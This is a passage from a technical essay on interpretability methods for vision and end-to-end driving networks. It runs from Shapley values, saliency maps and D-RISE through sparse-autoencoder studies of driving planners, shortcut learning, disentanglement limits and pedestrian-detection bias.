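where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

The values 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4, which is 0.5 too much. Subtracting half of that excess from each gives the same Shapley values. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises related methods for always splitting such interactions equally, regardless of how the model's output changes between one input and another.

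A verifier learns more from the table than from either pair of numbers. A pedestrian away from any crossing still scores 0.8, which is reassuring. A crossing with no visible person scores 0.6, which would be a false alarm if the threshold were 0.5. But the table doubles in length with each added feature, so engineers usually need a summary.

SHAP, a widely used family of methods, applies Shapley values to machine learning. It needs a definition of an "absent" feature, and commonly replaces the feature's value with values from other examples. A feature's effects can also cancel out when they are averaged. If a feature raises the output by 0.2 in one order and lowers it by 0.2 in the other, its Shapley value is zero even though the output depends on it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of classifiers and regression models in which the only relevant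 feature has a SHAP score of zero.

### Gradients

Gradient methods need far fewer runs of the network. Let S(x) be the score for one class, where x is the list of pixel values. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of S with respect to every pixel, which for the camera frame at the crossing means about 6.2 million derivatives. Plotted as a heat map, they form a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set out the main variants:

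- Gradient: ∂S/∂x, the effect of a very small change in each pixel.
- Gradient times input: x × ∂S/∂x, multiplied pixel by pixel.
- Integrated Gradients: (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα, where x̄ is a baseline such as a black image.
- SmoothGrad: (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ), the average of a saliency map E over N copies of the image with random noise gᵢ added.
- Guided backpropagation: the gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU step on the way back.
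- Grad-CAM: the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer's activation maps, which gives a coarser picture.

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation, where a feature's gradient falls to zero because the score has stopped rising. Suppose a red-light score equals 2b, where b is the lamp's brightness, until it reaches 1 and stays there. At b = 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the lamp appears irrelevant. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the path from b = 0 to b = 0.8. The slope is 2 for five-eighths of that path and zero for the rest, so the average is 1.25. Multiplying by 0.8 attributes the whole score of 1 to the lamp.

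### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion is an intervention on the image. The engineer covers a small square with grey, runs the network, records the drop in the score, and repeats this across the whole frame. Because occlusion covers only one area at a time, it can miss redundant features, as with the 0.3 and 0.1 above.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, instead hid many random areas at once. Their method needs no access to the network's weights, which *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, counts as its main advantage. RISE was built for classifiers, which give one score per class. A detector produces many candidate boxes, and when part of the image disappears, the boxes can move, change class or vanish. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, therefore adapted the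 method to detectors under the name D-RISE. It works as follows:

1. Generate thousands of random masks. Each one starts as a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16, in which every cell has a 50% chance of being visible.
2. Describe the target detection by its box L, its class probabilities P and, for detectors that have one, an "objectness" score O for whether the box contains anything.
3. Run the detector on every masked image and collect the candidate boxes.
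4. Compare each candidate j with the target t, using s = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ. IoU is the overlap score that Schwalbe used, shared area over total area. The highest s becomes the weight of that mask.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

Pixels that were visible when the detection survived get high totals. If s matched the confidences in the worked example, and the masks hid the outline and the context independently half the time, the average totals per mask would be 0.425 for the outline, 0.375 for the context and about 0.288 for the background. The outline's and context's totals would then exceed the background's in the ratio 55 to 35, the same as the ratio of their Shapley values. Random masking can therefore detect redundant features whose importance one-at-a-time occlusion understates.

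D-RISE can also produce a map for an object the detector missed, because the engineer can supply any box as the target. In one image, a detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps, which suggests the failure came late in processing. When averaged over many images, the maps for sinks were bright above the box, where the tap usually is.

Petsiuk and colleagues also planted a known flaw in a detector, YOLOv3, by training it on images with a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant and stop sign. When they moved the dot, it could make the detector report a hydrant that wasn't there, and the map showed the dot as the cause. On ordinary detections, the brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 73% for gradients and 52% for Grad-CAM. However, an accurate map would score poorly on this measure if the detector relied on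 context instead of the object itself. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image on YOLOv3 and 170 on Faster R-CNN, an older detector, which limits it to laboratory use. Both were research detectors trained on general photographs.

A masked frame also looks unlike anything on a real road, so the network may react to the mask as well as to the loss of the feature. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) uses a generative model to set one feature to its average value while keeping the image realistic. In one test, a classifier sorted drawings of ellipses into two classes that differed only in aspect ratio. Removing that feature cut its accuracy from 87% to 49%, about chance, while removing random features left it at 79%. The other tests used brain scans and cell nuclei. To use the method on a driving network, someone would first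 have to write a formula that computes the feature from the image, which is easy for an ellipse's aspect ratio but hard for "crossing context".

### Activation patching

Activation patching intervenes inside the network, so it can test a hidden feature directly. To check whether a suspected red-light feature affects braking, an engineer would:

1. take two frames that differ only in the colour of the light;
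2. run the red frame and store its activations at one layer;
3. run the green frame, but replace its value along the red-light direction with the stored one;
4. let the remaining layers finish the calculation and record the planned braking.

The usual score is (y_patched − y_green) / (y_red − y_green), where y is the planned braking in each run. If the planned braking is 0.2 metres per second squared for green, 3.0 for red and 1.6 after the patch, the score is 0.5, so patching this one direction reproduces half the effect of changing the light from green to red.

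An important feature can still get a low score if another direction carries the same information. The patch can also create a combination of activations that no real scene would produce.

### Whether the maps depend on the network

A saliency map can highlight a pedestrian without reflecting anything the network has learned, since an edge detector, which makes no use of the network, would highlight the pedestrian too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it cannot explain what the network has learned.

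Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed much the same after the weights were randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The signs of their values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible because both methods multiply by the input. Someone judging by eye could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

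The results of the weight test depend partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) found that the result depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 did well with all four methods tested, while guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after the weights were randomised. The paper's ranking is based on visual judgements of 15 detections. Researchers still use the weight test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for a good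 explanation but far from sufficient.

### Cues that nobody suspects

An attribution method would be most useful to a verifier if it revealed that a model relied on a spurious feature nobody had suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that some models learned to rely on it. They then compared attribution maps from these models with maps from models that did not rely on the added feature.

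When the images contained the tag and the engineer knew to look for it, the faulty models' maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps of models that ignored the tag also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a fault. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal the fault, and the blur was hard to find in any case.

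In a study with similar results, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. For faulty models, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants knew there might be a false cue. Only those who knew of this possibility and used TCAV, the concept-vector method, rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score the methods and offers more hope that some of them can detect unknown cues.

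An engineer who suspects that a pedestrian detector relies on painted stripes can check, preferably by editing the stripes out of the image. But engineers cannot rely on a saliency map to reveal a feature they have never thought of, such as the shadow of a footbridge.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It covers methods with two properties that people often cite in their favour:

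- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The problem is easiest to see with a single feature, because completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(x) − E[f(X)]. If the output is 0.5 at x and averages 0.5 over the baseline, the attribution is zero. The output could still be flat, rising steeply or falling around x, because the model's behaviour further away can always bring the average back to 0.5.

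The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. And the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any test based only on the attribution,

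specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is a test's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour in question when a model has it, and specificity is its worst-case chance of ruling it out when a model does not. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, and no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result concerns guarantees, so an attribution may still be right about a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks have some regularity that makes attributions more reliable in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so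 they are weaker evidence about large regions such as a body outline.

All these methods still work on linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, an engineer can define the question precisely and run the network many times. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, n random trials will detect a real effect with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q depends on that rate, the range of the change and the size of effect that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features in which about 20,000 runs are enough for a 90% chance of detection. With one feature and the same settings, q is 0.4 and five runs are enough. Direct testing therefore takes few runs when the engineer has a specific suspicion, but the number needed grows quickly without one.

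Retraining can also change which features a network relies on. If outlines and crossings usually appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies mainly on outlines and the next a network that relies mainly on crossings, so an accurate ranking of their importance has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, mostly tables of numbers, and recommends averaging importance over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. The average describes the training procedure well, but a certifier would still need to measure the one network that the car runs.

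### The car's own motion as a shortcut

A simple intervention on end-to-end driving models revealed a large dependence that the usual scores had not shown. Researchers often evaluate these models in open loop, which means they compare the planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, and the car never acts on the plan. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined this practice on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They built a small network, Ego-MLP, that used no camera input, only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command.

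The table compares it with two research models, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that keeps the current speed. All figures are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Distance from the human's path (m) | Collisions with objects | Collisions with kerbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
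| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |

On the two standard measures, the network that received no images performed as well as those that did. One reason is that 73.9% of the data shows the car driving straight, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues then fed VAD blank images. Its perception outputs collapsed, but its planned paths barely changed. When they instead set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd. A good open-loop score was therefore no evidence that the plan depended on anything in front of the car.

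Li and colleagues added the kerb measure because the usual ones did not penalise running off the road. The blind network does worse than the full models on this measure. Waymo's later end-to-end driving dataset concentrates on rare situations such as construction zones, where continuing as before is less likely to work. Some later models also restrict how information about the car's motion enters the network.

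### A planner examined feature by feature

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) took both steps, then measured what the resulting planner uses. The planner is a research model trained on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public dataset, and no vehicle in service runs it. It takes one front camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion (the ego history) and a route intent of straight, left or right. The history and the intent enter only through one list of 384 activations, called the query. Four successive blocks add information from the image to the query. The planner then generates 50 possible five-second paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, slightly better than the 1.48 to 1.50 metres of three comparable models.

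Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the query after each block, with 24 of 384 dictionary entries active at a time. The dictionary is no larger than the query itself, so it has no room for the extra features that superposition would allow. They grouped entries from the last block that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four clusters:

- 64 entries for driving straight while slow or stopped;
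- 36 for left turns;
- 34 for driving straight at high speed;
- 27 for right turns.

Matching each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy. The route intent was an input to the query, so it is unsurprising that it could be recovered. The accuracies for each intent (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left, 86.4% for right) also imply that straight driving made up roughly 78% to 89% of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would have been that accurate. The clusters show that the dictionary is orderly, but not that it represents the content of the camera images.

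To separate the effects of the inputs, the team took 9,000 images and ran each with all three intents and two artificial histories, one with the car stopped and one with it moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the dictionary entries among the inputs and their interactions. An interaction is the part of the variance that arises because the effect of one input depends on another, as when a red light has a larger effect if the car is moving.

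| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent and history together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and history together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

About a third of the variance involves the image at least in part, so the planner, unlike Ego-MLP, is not blind. The other two-thirds involves only the intent and the history. These shares depend on the inputs the team chose, because pairing every image with all three intents makes intent vary more than it does on the road. The shares also measure variation inside the network, and a small part of that variation could have a large effect on braking. Li and colleagues' blank-image test would check more directly whether the plan needs the camera.

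Gagvani and colleagues tested the plan with edited images, keeping the history and the intent the same. A vision-language model proposed changes for 1,000 scenes, and an image generator produced 615 edited versions, including 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. In the examples shown, turning a light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Both edits also strongly shifted a few dictionary entries. Another edit failed, adding a stop sign in an odd place and deleting some parked cars. In a further example, the added stop sign was clear but barely changed the plan.

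These edits show that the image can change the plan, but not which dictionary entries are responsible. To find out, the team steered individual entries. They took the scenes where an entry was most active, raised its value in steps, converted the dictionary entries back into a query, and ran the rest of the planner. Some entries had strong, consistent effects. Raising entry 137 increased braking in all 64 of its test scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average.

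If an entry rises when a light turns red, and the planner brakes because of that entry, then raising it by hand should also cause braking. The two experiments agreed on direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The size of an entry's response to the edit correlated only weakly with the size of its effect on braking (r = 0.172), so differences in visual response account for about 3% of the differences in braking effect (r²). Using the visual response to predict the braking effect would reduce the typical error by only 1.5% compared with always guessing the average.

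The link may be weak for several reasons. The image generator sometimes changed more than the intended object. The steering used scenes where the entry was already active, which were not necessarily the edited scenes. The planner may also spread information about a red light over several entries, so changing one has little effect, as with the body outline and the crossing.

An inspector could not infer an entry's role in braking from its response to a red light. Ordinary correlations in the driving data were a better guide for some outputs (r = 0.43 for braking and 0.69 for sideways movement), but the relation was negative for path curvature (r = −0.29).

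The team also used the dictionary to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths, which reduced the error by 3.44%. The same correction based on the raw query reduced it by 2.74%, so most of the gain did not depend on the dictionary. All these tests were open-loop, and nobody has yet measured how a car behaves when it acts on the steered plans.

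## Whether features are independent inside one network

An engineer who has found one hidden feature for red lights and another for the car ahead can rely on testing them one at a time only if the two are separate. Inside a single network, "separate" can mean statistically independent, functionally independent or irrelevant to the decision. Each needs its own measurement, and a network can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

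### Braking for the car instead of the light

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 approaches to a red light, and in 950 of them a stopped car is waiting ahead. A model that brakes only for stopped cars scores 95%, but it fails in the other 50 approaches, where the light is the only reason to stop.

Adding 1,000 approaches to a green light, with a stopped car ahead in 50 of them, hides the fault even better.

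| | Stopped car ahead | Clear road |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 950 | 50 |
| Green light | 50 | 950 |

The model now gets 1,950 of 2,000 approaches right, or 97.5%, because it acts correctly at every green light. An engineer who suspected the fault could score the four cells separately. Weighting clear roads and waiting cars equally would lower the score at red lights from 95% to 50%.

Statistical independence can be checked by counting. For two features that are each present or absent, the correlation is the difference between the diagonal products of the table, divided by the square root of the product of its row and column totals:

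φ = (950 × 950 − 50 × 50) / (1,000 × 1,000) = 0.9.

A value of 0 means no association and 1 means that the features always appear together. For features that vary continuously, correlation can miss relationships that do not follow a straight line, so engineers also use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

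Mutual information is zero only if the features are independent, and here it is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. The same measures work on hidden features. Gagvani and colleagues found their four clusters by linking dictionary entries whose on-off patterns had a correlation above 0.35.

Functional independence requires an intervention. The engineer changes one hidden feature, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether other features or unrelated outputs move.

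An engineer can test whether a feature is irrelevant to the decision by changing it in the scene and counting how often the decision stays the same. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses such a score for face classifiers, comparing predictions for an original photograph and an edited copy. The model that brakes only for the car would score 100% if every red light were edited to green. That would be a terrible result for a traffic light, which should affect the decision, though the same score would be good for coat colour.

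Four small examples show that none of the three properties implies another. The last column refers to the first feature named in each example.

| Features and network | Statistically independent | Functionally independent | Irrelevant to braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and car ahead, at right angles in the activations; the network brakes only for the car | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red light and pedestrian, unrelated in the data, with overlapping directions; the network brakes for either | Yes | No | No |
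| Red light and pedestrian, unrelated in the data, at right angles; the network brakes for either | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coat colour and hat colour, unrelated in the data, with overlapping directions; the network brakes for neither | Yes | No | Yes |

The second row is the two-neuron layer from earlier, where adding a red light lowers the pedestrian readout by 0.5, no matter how rarely red lights and pedestrians appear together.

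### Spillover between hidden features

Correlations take much less computation than interventions, but Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that correlations did not predict functional independence in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The team generated sentences with four labelled properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and controlled how strongly pairs of properties were correlated.

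By the correlational measures, sparse autoencoders did well. Most dictionary entries predicted only one property, although it generally took about ten entries to predict a property as well as possible. The team then took the entry that best matched each property, set it to five times its usual maximum, and used probes on the last layer to see what had changed. They calculated two ratios:

- Selectivity: the entry's effect on its own property, divided by the sum of its effects on the others.
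- Independence: the same effect, divided by the sum of the effects that the other properties' entries have on that property.

Both ignore the direction of the effects, and both can exceed 1. They averaged 0.45 and 0.43 for a top-k dictionary on Gemma, with only weakly correlated properties. A selectivity of 0.45 means the unintended changes add up to about 2.2 times the intended one.

But when Mueller and colleagues changed two entries at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of 0.98 or higher). Changing an entry also affected other properties, but the entries did not interact. If a driving network behaved like this, a tester could still examine hidden features one at a time and add up the effects, as long as they recorded every output, not just the intended one. Gagvani and colleagues steered only one entry at a time, so their results cannot show whether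 effects on braking add up.

An apparent lack of effect also needs checking, because it can easily be mistaken for independence. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of dictionary entries, points out that an entry can have exactly the right direction and still fail to activate when the feature is present. One of the audit's own steering tests gave an effect of exactly zero because of a sign error. The entry pointed the opposite way from the feature, so the test pushed the network into a range where a ReLU step cut off the response.

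### Shortcuts in learned driving

A model that brakes for the car instead of the light has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but is not the reason for the correct action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that giving a model more information can make this worse. In an example retold in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), one model sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. A second model cannot see the light, so it has to learn from the road. Both have low training error, but only the second drives well.

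*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three shortcuts that researchers have found in learned planners: copying the driver's previous action, relying on the car's own motion, and relying on the navigation system's target point. *Driving on Memory* (2026) examines a related weakness in the benchmarks, which is how well a planner can score when it has stored information about the static scene but cannot see current traffic.

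One broad response is to change the training. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a dictionary of typical driving contexts and uses it to adjust the model's internal descriptions of the scene, so that the model depends less on which things happen to occur together. The paper reports better robustness on data designed to induce this kind of confusion. The other response is to correct the trained planner as it runs, without retraining it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) does this, using physical criteria to decide which cues should matter. Such outside criteria are useful because one cannot tell from the driving data alone that a stopped car is the wrong reason to stop at a red light.

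### A car ahead and a traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found signs of much the same shortcut inside a real network. They studied two end-to-end driving research models, GTRS and iPad. Both predict a score for each of many candidate paths and choose the best path. The score combines progress with items such as collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each item, while iPad concentrates on the overall score. The models run on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the planned path.

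Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on the activations just before the scoring step. They compared twelve versions to choose a dictionary for GTRS. The table shows six of them and the original model. Own-motion correlation measures how closely the best single entry follows each input about the car's speed, acceleration and route command. The driving score is the benchmark result with the dictionary inserted into the model.

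| Dictionary | Entries (active at once) | Variance explained | Own-motion correlation | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 (16) | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 (32) | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| Top-k, chosen | 256 (64) | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 (64) | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| Top-k | 1,024 (128) | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 (128) | 87.3% | 0.53 | 0.151 |
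| None (original GTRS) | – | – | – | 0.524 |

They chose 256 entries because larger dictionaries spread the motion inputs over more entries and seemed more likely to memorise individual drives, while smaller ones kept features less separate. The best dictionary for inspection therefore didn't have the best driving score. Inserting a dictionary also changed the model substantially. Before any edits, the largest top-k dictionary raised the driving score above the original model's, and the one with 128 entries lowered it by more than 0.1.

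Several entries responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. To trace their influence, Motzkus and Bernhard used gradients to shortlist entries, replaced each one with its average value (a form of activation patching), and measured how far each head's output moved. The car-ahead entries affected every head, which is partly sensible because a car in front limits progress. Their influence on the collision heads rose sharply, as it should, for paths that would hit the car.

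Entry 58 also influenced the traffic-light score, however. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the data, in which a close car ahead often means a junction with a light. Their explanation is plausible, but the measurement shows only the size of the influence, not whether it ever causes a wrong decision. A waiting car also provides some indirect evidence about the light. A better test would use approaches to a red light with no car ahead. The benchmark's own traffic-light result cannot show whether the influence causes errors, because it was 0.9987 out of 1 before any editing, which left almost no failures to explain.

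They found a plainer case of irrelevance in iPad. Removing the rear camera's image did not change the dictionary entries, and the model's prediction had no measurable gradient with respect to that image. The model had apparently learned to drive without the rear camera, perhaps because the training data rarely made its view useful. A verifier who saw a rear camera on the list of inputs might assume the model could respond to a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

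Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard removed three entries from the GTRS dictionary by setting them to zero. They picked entry 177 because it negatively influenced several heads, and entries 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also influential.

| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
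| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited model also beat the original GTRS, which scored 0.524. It did so by driving more cautiously, with about 16% less progress.

It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to new scenes. The table gives results on NAVSIM's evaluation data, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe no separate data for choosing the entries and no held-out test. If they chose and tested the entries on the same scenes, the reported gain is probably too high. They also report no control in which they removed three random entries, which matters because an unedited dictionary had already reached 0.552 and almost any change that makes a model more cautious might reduce collisions.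 The removal shows that the three entries jointly affect driving, but not what each contributes or whether any of them represents a specific mistake.

### Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee separate features

Verification would be easier if training produced separate features. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate follows one underlying factor of the scene, such as the distance to the car ahead or the brightness of the sky. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

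The core of the argument fits in two dimensions. Let z₁ be distance and z₂ brightness, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These mixtures are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A program that generates images from z₁ and z₂ could instead start from u₁ and u₂, convert them back, and produce the same images with the same frequencies. But changing the distance alone changes both u₁ and u₂. A learner trained only on the images cannot tell which pair generated them, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

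The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. The proof reshapes each factor's distribution into a bell curve, rotates the factors so that every coordinate mixes all of them, and then reverses the reshaping. Statistical independence among learned features therefore gives an inspector no evidence that they are the right ones, since u₁ and u₂ are both wrong even though they are perfectly independent.

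The result covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and his co-authors say that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Sparse autoencoders assume, for example, that only a few features are active at a time. If distance and brightness rarely departed from their usual values together, representing a change in either one would usually take two active entries with the mixtures but only one with the real factors, so training for sparsity would favor the real factors. Sparsity can also merge separate features. When 95% of red lights come with a waiting car, a dictionary can use one active entry instead of two by representing the light and the car together as "queue at a red light".

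Labels are the most direct remedy. In the language-model experiments of Mueller and colleagues, probes trained on labels identified the properties better than any dictionary did until the correlation between two properties reached about 0.9. Red lights and stopped cars have that same correlation in the example, where only 100 of the 2,000 approaches have one without the other.

Interventions can replace some of the labels. If someone fixes the distance at 20 metres in a simulator and lets everything else vary, one coordinate of the correct representation stops moving, while u₁ and u₂ both continue to vary. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that data from perfect interventions, which fix a factor regardless of its usual causes, can identify the factors up to their order and scale. With imperfect interventions, each recovered factor may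 still contain a few others. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that, for two factors, one perfect intervention on each can be enough even when the learner is not told which factor an intervention changed.

These proofs also depend on conditions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a method identifies the factors correctly but the resulting causal model wrongly predicts the effects of interventions. In driving, perfect interventions are easy to make in a simulator but nearly impossible on a street, so a verifier would also have to show that the simulator's images resemble real ones.

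### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A pedestrian's skin tone, age and clothing should make no difference to whether a detector finds them. Researchers usually check this by comparing miss rates between groups, rather than by editing one attribute and seeing whether the output changes. The two tests can give different results. A detector's output could stay the same after every edit to skin tone, but the detector could still miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people if more of the test images of dark-skinned people were taken at night.

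*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the miss rates of eight research detectors on 8,311 street images. On average the detectors missed 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults, and every detector did worse on children. A 2024 revision of the study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, gives averages of 43.9% and 23.8%.

The evidence for a general skin-tone gap is much weaker than the evidence for the age gap. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often, but nearly all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX (31 points) and RetinaNet (28 points). The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points, and some of them did slightly better on dark-skinned people. In the revision, the average gap across all eight is 0.44 points and not statistically significant, although an average near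 zero can hide a detector that does badly on one group.

Detection was worse at night for every group. In the first version, the average miss rate rose from 44% by day to 68% at night for children, and from 22% to 42% for adults. The night images contained only about 70 labelled children, so the 68% figure is rough. Women and men had almost equal miss rates by day, but at night the detectors missed 40% of women and 37% of men.

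Age may affect detection mainly through size. Children tended to have smaller bounding boxes in the images, and so did the pedestrians that the detectors missed. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the effect of size from that of age itself. A sharper camera might be the remedy if the cause is size, while more training images of children might be the remedy if it is age.

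*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined posture in a much larger sample, 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight research detectors it tested tended to miss people more often if their legs were together, their arms were straight or they were side-on to the car. Missing side-on pedestrians is a particular concern because people crossing the road are usually side-on. Hidden lower-body joints affected detection more than hidden faces did. For one detector, ALFNet, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the miss rate was 22 percentage points higher when the left hip was hidden but only 4 points higher when the left eye was. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, so this comparison showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

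Clothing can also affect whether cars already on the road brake for pedestrians. In tests by AAA, the US motoring organisation, automatic emergency braking avoided 60% of night-time collisions with a pedestrian dummy in 2025, up from none in 2019. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that high-visibility clothing improved the results of some systems and made others lose the pedestrian completely. Claims Journal's *IIHS: High-Visibility Clothing May Thwart Pedestrian Crash Prevention Sensors* (2025) reports that in a separate test by IIHS, a US road-safety institute, a Subaru stopped in time in every trial except one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips. These are driver-assistance systems, and because the tests measure the whole vehicle, the results do not identify which hidden feature is at fault.

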